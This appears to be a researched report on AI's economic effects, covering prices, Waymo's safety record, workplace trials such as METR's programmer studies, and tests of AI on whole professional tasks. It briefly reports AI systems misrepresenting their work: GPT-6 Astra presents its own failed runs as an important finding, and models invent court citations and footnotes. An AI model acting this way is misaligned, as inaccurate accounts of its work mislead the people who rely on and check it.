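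OpenAI's figure depends on how one counts sales through partners. In September many outlets reported $70 billion. *Axios* then reported in October that the true figure was $20 billion lower, because someone had adjusted the larger number to count partners' sales in full. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $80 on to the model's developer. The developer receives $80 but could report either $80 or $100. Anthropic counts such sales in full, so comparing the two companies' published figures overstates Anthropic's sales relative to OpenAI's. Under either method, customers are spending tens of billions of dollars a year on each company's models.

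The price of a given level of performance is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold per year. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report the price of scoring 75% on a set of hard science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could do this for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents.

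How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Prices fell by 50–52% per quarter in mathematics and by 39–43% in games. They fell by 66% per quarter just after a model first reached a given score, and by 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra until competitors catch up.

Investor subsidies can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, so doubling its prices would cover its losses if it kept all its customers. That increase would undo less than four months of a 13-fold annual fall.

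More importantly, the price of the model is only part of the cost of using it. In the invented example from the first section where a missed error does $500 of damage, an AI task costs $78, made up of $27 for running the model, $20 for a person's check and $31 for errors. If the model became 13 times cheaper, the total would drop only to $53. Making it free would save only $2 more, and further savings would have to come from fewer errors or quicker checks. The fall in price also applies to a fixed level of performance, so a buyer who always wants the newest and best model may see no fall at all.

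### Driverless cars as a worked example

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is the best-documented case of an AI system doing a dangerous job without a person checking each decision. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

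It took eleven years to go from the first project to a public service, and several more to reach large scale. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the institute's announcement, reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix was 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. By June 2026 the total for all cities was 271.3 million miles. *Fortune* reported in November that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

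Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. On Waymo's side of the comparison is every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Federal rules oblige the company to report these crashes. On the human side, researchers start with police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, leave out freeways, and divide by the number of miles people drove there. They then adjust the result twice:

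- They raise the human crash rate, because the federal road safety agency estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.
- They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo makes no such correction and still finds a 95% reduction, with about 3 crashes instead of 58.

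Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies with the kind of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid most collisions at an intersection but has less control over the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

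Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but Teoh and colleagues reached similar ones by another method. Three researchers read the written account of each crash and counted it if at least two of them judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results varied more by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also relied on Waymo's own figures for the number of miles driven.

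Both comparisons are with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and often drives an old car. An alert, sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. 271 million miles are also too few to compare death rates with confidence, because Americans average just over one road death per 100 million miles.

The figures also apply only to ordinary streets. *Fortune* reported that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one with no fix yet, according to *Carscoops*.

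Waymo's safety record and its freeway pause are consistent because they concern different driving conditions. Its cars are safe enough to drive on the streets of certain cities, but they are not yet ready for freeways where roadworks or police have changed the usual rules. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, in which a car needs no human supervision under stated conditions. No car has reached Level 5, which would mean driving itself anywhere a person could.

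Many other uses of AI could be ready in the same limited way. An office can let an agent process routine invoices and send unusual ones to a person, provided somebody knows which ones the agent handles badly. Waymo can keep its cars off roads that give them trouble, but it seems to have found this particular limit only when the cars crossed it. A fault in Waymo's software may be present in every car until the company repairs it, so it can endanger more people than one careless driver can. The repair also reaches every car, whereas human drivers improve individually.

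### Failed projects and uncaught errors

In 2025 many news stories said that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 projects that companies had announced. It found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use.

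That means the 95% includes organisations that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. To count as a success, a tool had to have a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, as described by users or executives, so one that saved everyone a little time might not qualify. General-purpose chatbots did much better, and about 40% of organisations had put them into use. The sample was small and not random, so these figures are rough. They suggest that most early attempts to build AI into a company's own processes disappointed the people paying for them, but companies run pilots partly to find out what does not work.

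Errors in legal documents are easier to verify. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected similar cases from courts around the world, and his database held more than 500 by the end of 2025. The true number must be higher, because the database includes a case only if a judge or an opposing lawyer notices the problem and the court records it. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate.

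These lawyers could have avoided the mistake by taking a few minutes to look up each citation, since an invented one has no matching case. But people stop checking when a tool is usually right.

Users have more trouble catching mistakes about the news, since they often ask because they do not know what happened. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. These reports leave out errors that users didn't notice and may include correct statements that they mistook for false ones. Expert graders are a better guide. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The assistants have changed a good deal since, so that percentage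 is out of date.

People seem aware of the problem. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 35% of respondents said their household used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted what it found.

The public record of AI failures is probably far from complete, because the companies that know most about them have good reasons not to disclose them. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator, and later admitted that the report was false. Even accurate crash reports are of limited use without mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily and its competitors do not. The institute's researchers therefore could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Driverless cars are still among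 the best-monitored uses of AI, whereas no law requires an accounting firm to report that its chatbot made a mistake on a client's taxes.

### Productivity and jobs

If AI saved a lot of work across the economy, it should eventually affect national statistics, but most firms do not see much effect yet. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives what AI had done to their companies over the past three years, and nine in ten reported no impact on employment or productivity. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut jobs by 0.7%. Employees, however, expected AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5%.

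The Census Bureau's survey is consistent with this. In the winter of 2025–26, the Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% reported an increase, and 2.0% reported a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

Some economists think the effects have begun to appear. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average rate of the previous decade, and that AI was part of the reason. But productivity growth often jumps for a year and falls back, and economists can't tell from the national figure alone what caused the increase.

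Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of millions of Americans. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. Sceptics attribute the fall to over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates, though the study compared workers within the same firms to rule out some such explanations. The result is also compatible with the Census answers, because a business that hires one fewer graduate and one more senior programmer will correctly report no change in total employment.

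AI use may have had so little visible effect for several reasons, the simplest being that people spend little time on it. The executives who reported their own use to Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours a week. If all workers used AI for that long in a 40-hour week and worked 20% faster during that time, they would gain 0.3 hours, or 0.75% of the week. A one-off gain of that size would not be visible among the normal fluctuations in national productivity, even though every user had benefited. If AI instead doubled their speed, the gain would be 3.75%, which would be much harder to miss.

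Spending on AI is also small compared with the economy. The $105 billion a year that Stewart reports for Anthropic and OpenAI is about 0.35% of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

Firms may also need time to reorganise, as factories did when they adopted electricity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a new technology can lower measured productivity at first. Staff spend hours on training and redesigning their work, which the statistics record as a cost long before the benefits arrive. Some benefits never appear in the statistics. If someone uses a free chatbot to help write a letter instead of paying a professional $100, measured output falls by $100.

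The less favorable explanation is that AI saves little time once people have checked and corrected its work. Researchers cannot easily distinguish this from a lag using surveys. In the household survey that USAFacts describes, 42% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, but this could be because AI raises productivity or because well-run firms are quicker to try new tools. Separating these two explanations requires an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the AI.

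## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI help and which don't. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be about equally able and their work about equally hard, so a difference in their results that is too large to be luck must come from the AI.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to Claude Code, its programming agent, for two months, starting in March 2026. The company's researchers compared them over six months with a control group, and also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use such agents. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that these early adopters started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers.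 In the randomized comparison, the gain was 14% for projects and 3.5% for papers. The confidence interval for papers, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. Much of the early adopters' lead probably came from the kind of researcher who tries new tools early, though they had also used the agents for longer.

This trial probably understates how much the agent helps people who use it. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who got free access. The trial therefore measured the effect of a free subscription, which raised use for data analysis by only 7 percentage points. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

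A comparison group helps even without random assignment. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 programmers before and after they began working with AI agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but reviews changed in the same way in projects where no agents were active. Without that comparison, the change might have been attributed to AI making people careless.

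### METR's first trial of programmers

The best-known trial of AI at work is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the typical project had over a million lines of code.

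Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer requested. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin toss, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three or writing longer code.

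The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The raw averages show an even larger slowdown of 34%, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the programmers' own estimates of how long each task would take without AI. Those estimates were fairly good, since tasks that the programmers expected to take longer generally did, although the programmers wrongly expected AI to speed them up.

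The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

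- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was greater on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked knowledge that long-standing contributors have but never write down.

Inexperience with the tools does not seem to have been the main cause, because people who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount.

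This doesn't mean that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up, but its participants wrote a very simple web server from scratch. They had no existing code to understand, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

The gap between how fast the programmers felt they worked and their measured speed is better supported than the slowdown itself. METR notes that the confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but is far from what the programmers believed. The gap also seems more likely to hold in other settings. But the evidence comes from only 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that measured both perceived and actual speed in the same group. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster.

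### The repeat trial

Programmers began to use more capable agents during 2025, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025 to keep its results current. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Researchers often express such results as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work, which here is about 1.2 for the returning programmers and 1.04 for the new ones. The confidence interval runs from a 38% cut in time to a 9% increase for the returning programmers, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

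METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, especially those who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, the trial lost the people who benefit most, and its estimate was too low.

Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Leaving out the tasks that AI helps with most lowers the measured uplift. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and that AI would save 6 minutes on each of five tasks and 72 minutes on each of the other five. If all ten enter the trial, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 13.5, an uplift of about 1.5. If the programmer submits only the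 five that AI barely helps with, the measured uplift is 1.05.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably made both problems worse, because people who find it painful to work without AI are less likely to do it for a third of the pay. METR still thinks people refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI.

Agents also made working time hard to measure, because a programmer can start one on a task and do something else while it runs. Reporting the whole wait makes work with AI look slower than it was, but reporting only the minutes spent giving instructions could make it look faster, so the direction of the error is unclear. Some people also failed to finish tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks they did finish would make work without AI look too fast.

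Most of these faults hide gains from AI, so METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD (2026), found an average speed-up of 6%, rising to 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD got an average of about 20% by guessing that half of the relevant work was missing from the data and that AI helped more with that work.

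The refusals are evidence that programmers value AI, but not that it makes them faster. In the first trial, people also liked the tools even though they worked more slowly with them. METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or randomly choosing which programmers can use AI for all their tasks. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks but give them more reason to decline to take part. METR had listed no newer trial of programmers by late August 2026.

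### Estimates from code and surveys

Evidence that doesn't come from trials is more recent and suggests much larger gains. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

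Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the figure implies for Anthropic's research. The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics:

uplift = Mᵝ

M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. The formula assumes that AI does not help with anything else. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

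The result depends heavily on both inputs. Kwa notes that programmers in METR's first trial wrote code that was perhaps 1.8 times as long when they had AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, M falls to about 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. If researchers had also spent only 30% of their time on code, the formula would give an uplift of less than 1.6. Even a correct figure would apply only to the researchers' labour, not to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power.

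Epoch AI estimated effort instead of counting lines of code. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change to the public code of OpenAI's Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 main contributors. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days included changes that would have taken at least 24 hours in total without AI. A year later, 8% did. The 2% figure is based on only about two days out of 101, and for a typical change the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently.

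People's own estimates are also high. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its model Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

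Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported tenfold or greater gains on at least two questions about value. METR could look up the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

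| Evidence | Period | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | Speed on fixed tasks | 0.84 |
| METR's repeat | From August 2025 | Speed on fixed tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | Value, as people judge it | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | Speed, as people judge it | 3 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | March 2026 | Output, as people judge it | 4 |
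| Kwa's calculation | April–June 2026 | Research output per person at Anthropic | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic's records | April–June 2026 | Code merged per engineer | 8 |

Better models probably explain part of the rise from the top of the table to the bottom. But the rows also measure different things, and the increase in code per engineer would be larger than the real gain even if every figure were accurate.

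### Why more code is not as much more output

AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. The third quantity, the true gain in value, lies between these two if people spend their time sensibly.

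In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week. AI reduces the old work to 32 hours, and the researcher spends the other 8 having an agent build charts and small programs that would have taken 160 hours by hand. The uplift on old tasks is 40/32, or 1.25. The uplift on new tasks is 200/40, or 5, because the whole week's work would have taken 200 hours by hand. A researcher who makes that comparison will feel five times as productive. But if the charts and programs are worth as much as 12 hours of the old work, the gain in value, which is what matters to an employer, is only 52/40, or 1.3.

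Cunningham and Whitfill call such extras "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have bothered with when they took longer. They suspect these tasks are common with AI and help explain why workers feel so much more productive than they appear in the national statistics.

Extra code also has to pass through other stages before anyone can use it. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) analysed the records of 718 firms, comparing early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% but had no statistically significant effect on the number of finished pieces of work. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%. The delay came from review, where a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. Anthropic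 reports the same bottleneck among its own engineers.

A second large study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found a similar pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, their projects by 50% and their software releases by 30%, but people did not download correspondingly more apps. Neither study randomly assigned the tools, but unlike the eightfold figure, both measured what happened after the code was written.

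Arithmetic explains much of the loss. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole project takes 56% as long, an uplift of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Kwa's formula gives a higher number because, in it, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, such as ideas and careful review. Chen and Stratton's results suggest that extra code is a rather poor substitute for these in ordinary firms. An AI laboratory may be different, since its researchers can use extra code to run more experiments.

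### Customer support and medicine

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is one of the largest workplace studies outside programming. It covers about 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies that staff could use, edit or ignore. The company gave it to different people at different times, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting. This method is not quite as reliable as assigning the assistant at random, but it is much more reliable than comparing people who chose to use it with people who refused.

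Workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained very little and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past chats which replies worked, so it gave beginners some of the best workers' methods. With its help, workers with two months' experience did about as well as unassisted workers with over six months' experience. Because a solved problem is finished work, these gains are less likely to disappear later than gains in lines of code.

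The strongest medical evidence comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, a specialised image-reading AI scored each examination for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones.

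Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that, in a trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists than the control group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The higher detection rate does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a more important test, since many of them are ones that screening missed. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening.

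Language models have also helped clinicians make fewer mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Penda Health that covered 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi in 2025. Randomly selected clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so the study did not show that fewer errors led to better health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result because the tool used its model.

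Giving people a chatbot without further help has worked less well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the several offered. Doctors can have similar trouble. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, those with GPT-4 diagnosed written cases hardly better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone outscored both groups.

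### Who gains, and how quickly the results age

Beginners have gained most where the AI could pass on what experts knew, as in customer support. Experts gained least on work they knew well, at least with the models of early 2025. AI clearly helped with short, common tasks that involved similar cases, such as answering support chats and reading X-rays. The successful medical systems were also a fixed part of the work. A radiologist read every X-ray, and the Nairobi tool checked visits without a clinician having to remember to ask it.

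Human checking may be weaker than it looks, though. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code. Where several choices were reasonable, the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour. The analysts made the same choice as the agent 86% of the time. If they had ignored it, they would have matched it at most half the time. Following a reasonable suggestion is not a mistake, but people who agree this readily will probably also accept some bad ones.

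Beginners who gain from using AI may also learn less. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial with 52 programmers. Those who had AI help understood the work less well afterwards, except when they had used the AI for explanations instead of having it do the task. A firm that relies on junior staff and AI could therefore end up with fewer people able to check the AI's work.

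All these trials share one weakness, which is that AI changes faster than researchers can run and publish them.

| Study | When people used the AI | When results appeared | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 2020–21 | 2023, then in a journal in 2025 | Assistant using GPT-3 |
| Swedish screening | 2021–22 | 2023 to January 2026 | Specialised image reader |
| METR's first trial | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
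| Nairobi clinics | 2025 | July 2025 | GPT-4o |
| METR's repeat | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Agents of late 2025 |
| Anthropic's social scientists | From March 2026 | December 2026 | Claude Code |

The delay matters less for screening, because a hospital can keep using the system that the trial tested. Some of the delay was unavoidable because researchers had to wait about two years to see which women developed cancer between screenings. METR published its first programming results within weeks, but hardly anyone would choose the models it tested for the same work in December 2026.

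Evidence that AI helps should usually stay valid longer than evidence that it doesn't. If an assistant using GPT-3 made support staff faster, a better model in the same role probably will too, unless it costs too much or people stop checking its output. The 19% slowdown may not apply to later models, because developers have been working to reduce the unreliability that helped cause it.

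## Tests of AI on whole pieces of professional work

Several research groups have given AI systems whole jobs to do without the human partner who could catch mistakes in the trials of AI help. They judged the finished work as an employer or client would, and most of it fell short. But scores are rising quickly, and they differ so much between tests that the same model can match professionals on one and fail almost every task on another.

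### How these tests differ from ordinary benchmarks

A typical benchmark question includes everything needed to answer it, and a computer can mark the answer. Real jobs are seldom like this. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which describes a test of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that the rule requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have warned her in case the sale was delayed. A benchmark that checked only the answer to her question would have given the agent full marks.

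A test of a whole job gives the AI the background material an employee would have, and the AI must find what is relevant. People usually grade the finished work, which must meet the standard required of a professional to pass, regardless of how well other AI systems do. This makes the tests slow and expensive, so they tend to have few tasks, and researchers often cannot test a new model until months after its release.

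### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small first attempt. In February the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. They failed all three:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty settings. The site ran, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
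- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of a finished article to a newsletter site, but made up the footnotes. Ho finds this job tedious rather than difficult, and it takes about two hours.

Hong and colleagues followed this with a larger test in October. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

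Hong and colleagues graded the products with rubrics that listed what Epoch would require from an employee doing the same work. A score of 100% would mean that a product met every requirement and that Epoch would be content to leave that task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Both did best on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, and did worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Models with published weights, which anyone can run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

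In November, Hong reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of an outside contractor when they analysed a data centre.

If the grading was equally strict both times, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. With so few tasks, some of that rise could be due to chance.

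### What a score of 65% means

Rubric items are not equally difficult, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such an error can ruin a well-written, correctly formatted report.

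A model can also score well on average while fully completing few tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), the software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most leading models averaged 85% to 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Small error rates compound across a task's requirements, as they do across an agent's steps. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 89% of the time will meet all ten in only 31% of its attempts.

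Work that fails can still save time. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write, but an AI draft takes only two hours to check and four to fix, saving four hours. If the mistake is in the design of an experiment, though, someone has to run the experiment again, and the draft may save no time. Epoch's scores don't show which case is more common, because they measure how much was wrong, not how long it would take to fix.

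The scores may also slightly understate how useful AI is to Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and this lowered the average. Epoch now partly automates that step. The standard is also high because it includes Epoch's own style, which a competent outsider might get wrong too.

Hong found several faults that recurred in the models' research work:

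- They reused existing ideas when the task called for new ones.
- They relied on their first attempts.
- They struggled to pick out the key findings. Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with a graphic in October, when it crowded so much information into a chart that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.
- They preferred their own output to better work by people.

Asking a model to review its own work may not reduce the need for human checking, because a model that cannot tell that a person's version is better will probably miss what is wrong with its own.

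### Three other designs

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request and any files needed, and usually calls for something like a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other members of the same profession compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

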